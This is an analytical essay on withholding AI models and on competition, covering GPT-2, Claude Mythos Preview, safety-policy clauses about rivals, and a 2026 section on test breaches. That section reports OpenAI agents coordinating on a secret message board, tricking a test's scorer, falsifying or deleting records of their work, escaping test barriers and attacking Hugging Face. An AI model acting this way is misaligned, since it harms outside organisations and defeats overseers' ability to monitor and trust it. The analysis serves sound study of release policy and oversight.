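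This worked fairly well for six months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it knew of no public release of a full-size model. The software company Hugging Face had adopted a similar staged approach, as had a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had built a comparable model called Grover. AI21 Labs, a startup, released only a small version of its own text generator and pointed out that it was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes one exception to this restraint. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI.

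That same month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, published a full-size replica. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The replica performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the texts they tested. Gokaslan and Cohen built it by adapting Grover's code, much of which they found ready to use, although the Grover team had held back its largest models.

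One release was enough to end the restraint of every other group, as Bostrom and colleagues' model of independent decisions would predict.

### Was GPT-2 worth holding back?

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, and that it plainly was not. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, the two students wanted to show that recreating the model did not require an elite laboratory. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so withholding them hurt people trying to detect it. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples of text from each of the model's four versions, and researchers could train a detector on those without the full model.

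OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output, but considered this too unreliable to use alone. If 1% of a million posts were synthetic and a detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 9,500 synthetic posts along with 49,500 genuine ones.

OpenAI's research partners found that GPT-2 could deceive people. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, 72% of one group judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", even though the students' replica had been public for more than two months. OpenAI acknowledged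 that it could not know about every threat. Still, GPT-2 was most likely not very dangerous, and if so, OpenAI prevented little harm by withholding it for nine months.

In a Cornell survey, readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. That reasoning deserves some caution, because comparing each version only with the one before it ignores how small increases add up, as in Glover's example of the bandits. With GPT-2 the total increase was also small, so comparing them this way did no harm.

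OpenAI also held the model back to set an example. Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test of staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had concluded that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed adding a neutral board to decide who gets early access. Otherwise, outside auditors might keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing their access.

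A model can also leak during early access. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the parameters afterwards. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Withholding a model becomes less effective as computing gets cheaper, even if nobody breaks the hold. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that he can now train a model in about three hours, for $73, that outperforms GPT-2. GPT-2's original training run cost about $43,000.

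### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it.

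Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, so they could fix their systems before attackers obtained something similar. Project Glasswing started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Google, a direct competitor, was one of the 11 partners, so Anthropic was evidently more worried about attackers than about helping a rival.

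The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, called giving them extra time "a reasonable trade-off". But Anthropic chose the partners itself, which the proposal for a neutral board was meant to avoid. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The simulated company had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the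 result is much better evidence of danger to poorly protected networks than to well-protected ones.

### Did OpenAI catch up within weeks?

The Institute reported on 30 April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this to mean that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. On 13 May the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that anyone could use the OpenAI model.

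The AI Security Institute then published further results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, including results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Institute's report | Runs that finished the 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 30 April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
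| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 therefore did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview and half as well as the newer one. Ten runs each are too few to show that the newer version is better than GPT-5.5. If the two were equally good and finished 9 of their 20 runs between them, Mythos would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs of a second simulation, which no model had finished before. The Decoder describes that simulation as an attack on an industrial control system.

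Broader evidence also favours Mythos. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits known weaknesses. The version of Mythos that Anthropic had given its partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI thinks some people saw no difference because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and others because they relied on tests where both models were already near the maximum score.

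So OpenAI probably matched the weaker version within weeks, but not the one that defenders were using.

### Anthropic's own release

Anthropic ended the hold before any rival had clearly matched the stronger version. On 9 June it released Fable 5, its first model of the Mythos class for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received Mythos 5, for which Anthropic planned to lift some of the safeguards.

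On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Anthropic released Fable 5 just one week later. The safeguards may have been nearly finished, since Anthropic had planned in April to try out new ones on a less dangerous model. Or Anthropic may have accepted weaker protection than it wanted because GPT-5.5 was already on sale. Either would explain the change, but only the second would be an example of competition lowering a standard.

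A later suspension took Fable 5 off the market for about 18 days. The students who had published the GPT-2 replica could not have withdrawn their model in the same way.

### How long it took others to match

The time to match runs from the decision to hold a model back until someone else releases a comparable one. For Mythos Preview, it depends on the version and on the starting date, since Anthropic announced its decision in April but Amodei dates the hold from February.

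| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 14 February 2019 | 7 April 2026 |
| Comparable model from someone else | August 2019, the students' replica | By 13 May 2026, GPT-5.5 (weaker version only) |
| Time to match from the announcement | About six months | At most five weeks |
| Developer's own general release | 5 November 2019 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 |
| Length of the hold from the announcement | Almost nine months | Two months |

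OpenAI matched the weaker version within about three months, counting from February. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough guess for the stronger version. If OpenAI's models stayed 2 to 3 months ahead of the trend, one would reach the stronger version's level, 7 months ahead of the trend, about four or five months after April, in August or September 2026. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

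An OpenAI model that matches Mythos Preview does not necessarily give everybody a dangerous capability, because OpenAI can add safeguards to its hosted models and block users. An open-weight model that matches it would be more useful to an attacker, who could run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about 4 months behind the best closed ones, and the AI Security Institute estimates 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. A lag of 4 to 7 months from 7 April would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. It could well take longer, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead.

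The six-month wait for GPT-2 also ended with a model that anyone could download, and it falls within the Institute's current range. Training a frontier model now costs far more than $50,000, but the wait for an open copy has apparently not grown much.

A developer has the most reason to delay releasing a model when it plans to publish the parameters, because it cannot recall them afterward. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model to run more safety tests.

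### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities (those rated high or critical). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to the update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* published that day. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

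Repairs were much slower in open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of them.

| Serious vulnerabilities in open-source software | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
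| Patched by the maintainers | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the 530 flaws to maintainers without checking them first, because the maintainers had asked for them directly. Only 14% of the 530 had a patch. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts flaws of every severity and puts the patched share at about 6%, or 97 of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

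Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures. Anthropic has a fair answer to part of this, since publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and the software industry normally gives maintainers 90 days before disclosure. For many of its early findings, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered the document, which will let them verify individual findings but not the totals.

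The hold was also shorter than the 90-day convention. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the 90 days would have ended on 6 July, nearly four weeks after Fable 5 came out. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June, many of them in power, water and healthcare, had at most one week with Mythos Preview before the public got a model of the same class. They still benefited if Fable 5's safeguards worked, because attackers could then use less of the new model's capability.

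It is also unclear how much the defensive work depended on withholding the model from everyone else. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The organisations had a better model but also a large budget for using it, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms.

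Anthropic reported that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster than the open-source volunteers in large part because they were fixing their own code. So by May, defenders needed people to write and install patches more than they needed a better model. Holding Mythos Preview back for another month would have helped most where people were available to do that work.

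The credits and the early warning would have been useful even if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. The hold itself kept attackers from using Mythos Preview to turn known flaws into working attacks, the task where Epoch AI found the model's clearest advantage. This could have greatly helped the organisations that did install patches in those two months, though nobody has measured how many attacks it prevented. GPT-5.5 was weaker at this task, which limits what sceptics can conclude from the lack of a catastrophe after its release.

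### What the hold cost Anthropic

Amodei later said that Anthropic lost much of its lead of several months by holding the model back from February to June. He wants rules that would bind Anthropic's rivals too, so he has a reason to emphasise what a company loses by acting alone. The claim is plausible for sales, because if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in February, it could have been the only seller of such a model until GPT-5.5 arrived. Anthropic did earn something from restricted access. After the free credits, it charged $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

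The claim is less convincing for research. Anthropic could keep using the model internally, and by June it had a modestly better successor in Mythos 5. OpenAI would have continued developing GPT-5.5 whether or not Mythos was on sale. Anthropic's main loss was therefore the chance to profit from its lead while it lasted. It was willing to delay models again in November 2026.

That loss counts as part of *C* in the sum for the value of holding back. The two cases differ more in *h*, the harm that waiting could prevent. OpenAI had about six months before anyone published a copy of GPT-2, but there was little misuse to prevent. Anthropic had less time, but its partners used that time to repair flaws that attackers could have exploited.

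## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in a cyberattack. Its written safety policy has no threshold for that danger, so the company apparently used its own discretion. Safety policies are meant to limit such discretion, and some include clauses on what the company may do if its rivals take less care. Those clauses are the most direct written evidence of how competition affects a review.

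### From a promise to pause to version 3.4

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, in September 2023. It consisted of conditional promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. If it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, it would pause training and release. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) later said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

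Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. But the policy always had an exception that depended on what rivals did, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, of October 2024, it was much broader, and Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

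Other changes had little to do with rivals. In its first year Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late, and the 2024 version of its policy lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that its defences no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, not from a few employees. That may be right, but the timing shows that a company can relax a standard as it comes into force without a rival being involved.

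Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (24 February 2026) dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

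Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and it gave the power to request outside reviews to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees its public mission. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the structure of version 3.0.

### What Anthropic will do alone

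The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
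| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend such protections to more uses and share likely threats with policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security that can resist state-backed thieves |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that the models will not do so |
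| Automate AI research | Start ambitious security projects, log and monitor all critical development work, publish the findings | A strong argument that covers states, thieves, insiders up to the chief executive, and the model itself |

The gap between the last two columns widens as the models become more dangerous, so Anthropic's firmest promises cover the models it considers least dangerous. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row, but in the last row it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry and cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

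Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The reports follow that schedule rather than accompanying each release, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The Risk Reports also cover some internal models, which a review of public releases could miss.

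The reports take rivals into account through what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it on their own.

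### Appendix A, clause by clause

An appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" contains the only promises to delay a model that survive in the policy. There are three clauses.

The first applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles Armstrong's race, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

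The second clause covers the case where competitors have strong safeguards. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a convincing case for its safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it does.

The third applies when a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

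Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in January and needs six months to protect it properly against theft. No rival is expected to have one within a year, so the first clause applies and Anthropic waits. In April it learns that company B will have a comparable model in June. Anthropic still has three months of security work left, and what happens next depends on its rivals.

| What Anthropic knows in April | What Appendix A requires |
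|---|---|
| The news about B was wrong, and nobody is close | Wait until the work is finished |
| B can show that its safeguards are strong | Wait until Anthropic's protection is at least as good as B's |
| B's safeguards are weak | No delay |
| B's safeguards are strong, but company C is equally close and has weak ones | No delay |
| Nobody outside B can tell how good its safeguards are | No delay |

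In the last three cases, Anthropic could release the model with its security work unfinished. It would still have to publish a Risk Report and follow its own plan. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, but that is a statement of intent.

The fourth row matters most in a crowded industry. One careless company is enough to end the duty to wait, however careful the others are. If four rivals are close and each independently has an 80% chance of demonstrating strong safeguards, the chance that all four do so is only 41% (0.8^4). This is another form of the unilateralist's curse, since the least careful developer again decides the outcome.

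The first two clauses also apply only to extremely capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if automated research has plausibly made AI progress at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

This second test is harder to meet than it sounds. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that assesses AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But suppose progress was once 10 points a year, and would now be 6 without AI but is 11 with it. AI has nearly doubled the current pace, which is still only 10% faster than before. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count such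 a case. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research before either promise to delay took effect.

The third clause is the closest the policy comes to a race to the top. Amodei describes another way for good practice to spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own strategy, but it suggests why a rival might copy a safeguard that no rule requires.

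### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements in a capability area if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

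OpenAI thus starts from a high standard and may lower it, while Anthropic starts from a lower one and promises to raise it only in certain circumstances. Williams and Freund consider Anthropic's lower starting point one of the main changes in version 3.0, because its earlier policies also started high. The starting point matters when nobody knows much about a rival's safeguards, because OpenAI's full requirements then stay in force, whereas Appendix A usually creates no duty to delay.

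OpenAI's last condition also limits how far standards can fall. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 but not to 4. Two companies that both followed this condition could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to stay above the other. Both could still end up with safeguards only slightly better than the most careless developer's, unless the condition about overall risk stopped them. But the company that wants to release judges whether it meets that condition, and several companies could each find their own contribution too small to matter, like Glover's bandits.

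Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, is vaguer than OpenAI's policy and sets no comparable minimum level of protection. It treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little for society unless everyone adopts them, and warns that Google's own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, commits the company to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. On a natural reading, a capability is no longer unique once a competitor has released it, so a rival's release could lower Meta's estimate of the danger even if Meta's rules stayed the same.

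### The case for looser promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, defends it in a personal essay (Karnofsky, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wanted companies to work harder on safeguards, try out practices that could later become law, and agree more about the risks. METR's first proposal already allowed a company to continue if its rivals would not stop, provided it openly admitted its development was no longer safe.

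He thinks the old policy worked when its targets were ambitious but achievable. Researchers, engineers and sales staff had different priorities but needed to cooperate to protect models against jailbreaks for biological weapons, and they did so because the company had published a goal. The policy worked less well for security. Staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required, and he worries that focusing on model theft led the company to neglect more ordinary weaknesses.

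The higher levels were the main problem. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build defences against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. RAND, a research institute, says that its highest security level is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

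According to Karnofsky, a promise Anthropic could not keep also affected its judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced the company to stop, at enormous cost and, he thought, with little public benefit. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think anyone made an unreasonable decision. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. This fits his account of the pressure, but it also fits the less charitable view that Anthropic dropped the threshold because its models were approaching it, although he says he had argued for the change for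 about a year.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone. There is a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it was in that zone, and it was still there more than nine months later, after a large trial. Governments might think that a company that paused in the grey zone was raising a false alarm.

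Only part of this argument is about competition. A monopolist would also find the tests ambiguous and some security targets out of reach, and its staff would still dislike announcing bad news. But it could wait for years without losing its market position. The target was already difficult, and competition made it unacceptable to Anthropic.

The policy describes that competition as a collective action problem, but Karnofsky does not regard the race as a coordination problem and thinks that at least some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. If he is right about those rivals, reassuring them won't help much, because they are not waiting for others to be careful. Appendix A's second clause would then rarely take effect, since it applies only when every close competitor has strong safeguards.

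### Does the promise fail when it is most needed?

An obvious criticism of these clauses is that the safety promise lapses when rivals stop being careful, which is when the public most needs it.

A conditional promise can give a rival a reason to be careful that an unconditional promise cannot. In the first table for companies A and B, if A promises to review in full whatever B does, B gets 4 by cutting its own review short and only 3 by reviewing in full, so it has no reason to be careful. If A instead credibly promises to do whatever B does, B gets 3 by reviewing in full and 1 by cutting its review short, so it should review in full.

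A policy of matching a rival's precautions works only if the company can see what the rival does and respond before the harm occurs. It works much less well when there is a third company. If the third company cuts corners regardless, Appendix A no longer requires Anthropic to match the first rival's precautions, so that rival gains nothing by being careful.

The criticism is also right about some kinds of harm. A second badly guarded model may add little for an attacker who already has one, but it can still add to the risk of accidents. Suppose C's model has a 5% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a disaster, and Anthropic's has an independent 5% chance. Releasing both raises the total chance of a disaster from 5% to almost 10%. A rival's carelessness doesn't excuse that added risk, and an honest marginal risk analysis would have to include it. Yet Appendix A's promises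 to delay lapse for accident risks as well as misuse risks.

People also dispute what Anthropic had promised. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls that Anthropic employees almost always told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, written before the change, had already called the company's presentation of the policy misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thanks Anthropic for its honesty but says that it broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. This loss of trust is relevant to Appendix A, because a promise to match careful rivals is useful only if those rivals believe it.

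Williams and Freund at first criticised Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but came to view it more favourably. They share the worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had never thought it likely to pause. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it formally and used the exception to avoid pausing, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger it was adding. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks.

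Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge it. They write that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" most of the time. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, and some may copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure.

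The early evidence on the looser goals is mildly encouraging. Anthropic set a January 2027 deadline for building an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, nearly three months early. But Anthropic chose that goal because it thought it could reach it, and it judged the result itself, so its success is weak evidence of what it would do if a safeguard required a long delay.

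### Has anyone used these clauses?

No company is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under a clause about rivals. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation had not arisen, and kept that sentence in July. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on claims about Anthropic's own models, such as the claim that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. When Anthropic postponed training its next model that autumn, Amodei called the delay proactive and did not attribute it to any incident.

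The lack of an announcement is stronger evidence that OpenAI hasn't adjusted its safety policy in response to a rival than it is for Google or Meta. OpenAI has promised to announce any such adjustment, so a secret one would break its own rules. Google and Meta could let a rival's conduct influence a decision without telling anyone.

Anthropic's old policy also had an exception, but the company rewrote the policy instead of using the exception. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company needed the exception, but thought this would leave staff with two incompatible plans and teach other developers that companies drop such promises as soon as they become inconvenient. Rewriting is also easier, because Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

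## OpenAI in 2026: breaches during testing and a cancelled release

Between July and the end of September 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, and OpenAI twice stopped training its best models, released a model with the company's highest danger rating for cyberattacks, and cancelled the release of the next one. These events can support either trust or distrust in release review.

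### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. It gave a very hard cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, and had them work separately. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board that one of the agents had created. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised themselves into a hierarchy. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform.

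Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion. It reported the attack to the police and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, which it does not name.

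OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that it used only internally. The models were running with reduced safeguards, which is understandable in this kind of test because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. But it meant that OpenAI relied heavily on the barriers around the test environment, and the agents got through them.

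OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, to investigate. They concluded that the agents had coordinated several projects to trick the program that scored the test, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The agents had also found ways to falsify or delete the records of their own work, which is a problem for any reviewer who relies on such records. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

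OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Yet the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report (CyberScoop, *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*). OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). So outsiders examined what the agents did in the week of the attack, but the public depends largely on OpenAI's account of what its staff did in the two months before. The company did publish an account that embarrassed it, and it called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

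The number of agents also affects whether a test reveals a problem. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board that others will join. A trial with 100 agents would have a 1% chance of producing such a board, while a run with 20,000 agents would have an 86% chance. Bostrom and colleagues applied this arithmetic to separate decision-makers, but it also applies to many copies of one model. In this case, a single agent's board gave more than a thousand others a way to coordinate.

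### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, Meta and Google also lost control of tests. On 30 July Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude hacked three organisations. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company. The start-up Irregular had been testing the model's cyber skills, and a misconfiguration let the model reach the internet. On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a cybersecurity test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these incidents and adds that Google disclosed its breaches after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal.

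Any developer that wants to know how dangerous its model is has to let the model attack something. This is a simpler explanation than the race for why four competitors made such similar mistakes, though they may well have been hurrying. A monopolist would have to run the same kind of test and could also misconfigure the test environment, and a developer with rivals doesn't need their agreement to configure one properly.

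The best argument for a competitive cause concerns how OpenAI handled the early warnings. *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, lists the decisions OpenAI's employees faced: what to do when they found models coordinating to escape, and how quickly to resume testing the same models after a partial repair. Resuming after a partial repair could mean that the company feared losing time to its rivals, but it could equally mean that the team underestimated the danger or had an internal deadline set for other reasons.

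### Why a release review came too late

The attack on Hugging Face happened before anyone had to decide whether to release the main model involved to customers. OpenAI later said it had intended that model only for internal research. If so, the model might never have undergone a release review.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, is a partial exception. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), named Sol alongside a more capable model that was still unreleased. But even a perfect review of Sol as a product might not have prevented the attack, because the test used fewer safeguards than customers get with Sol.

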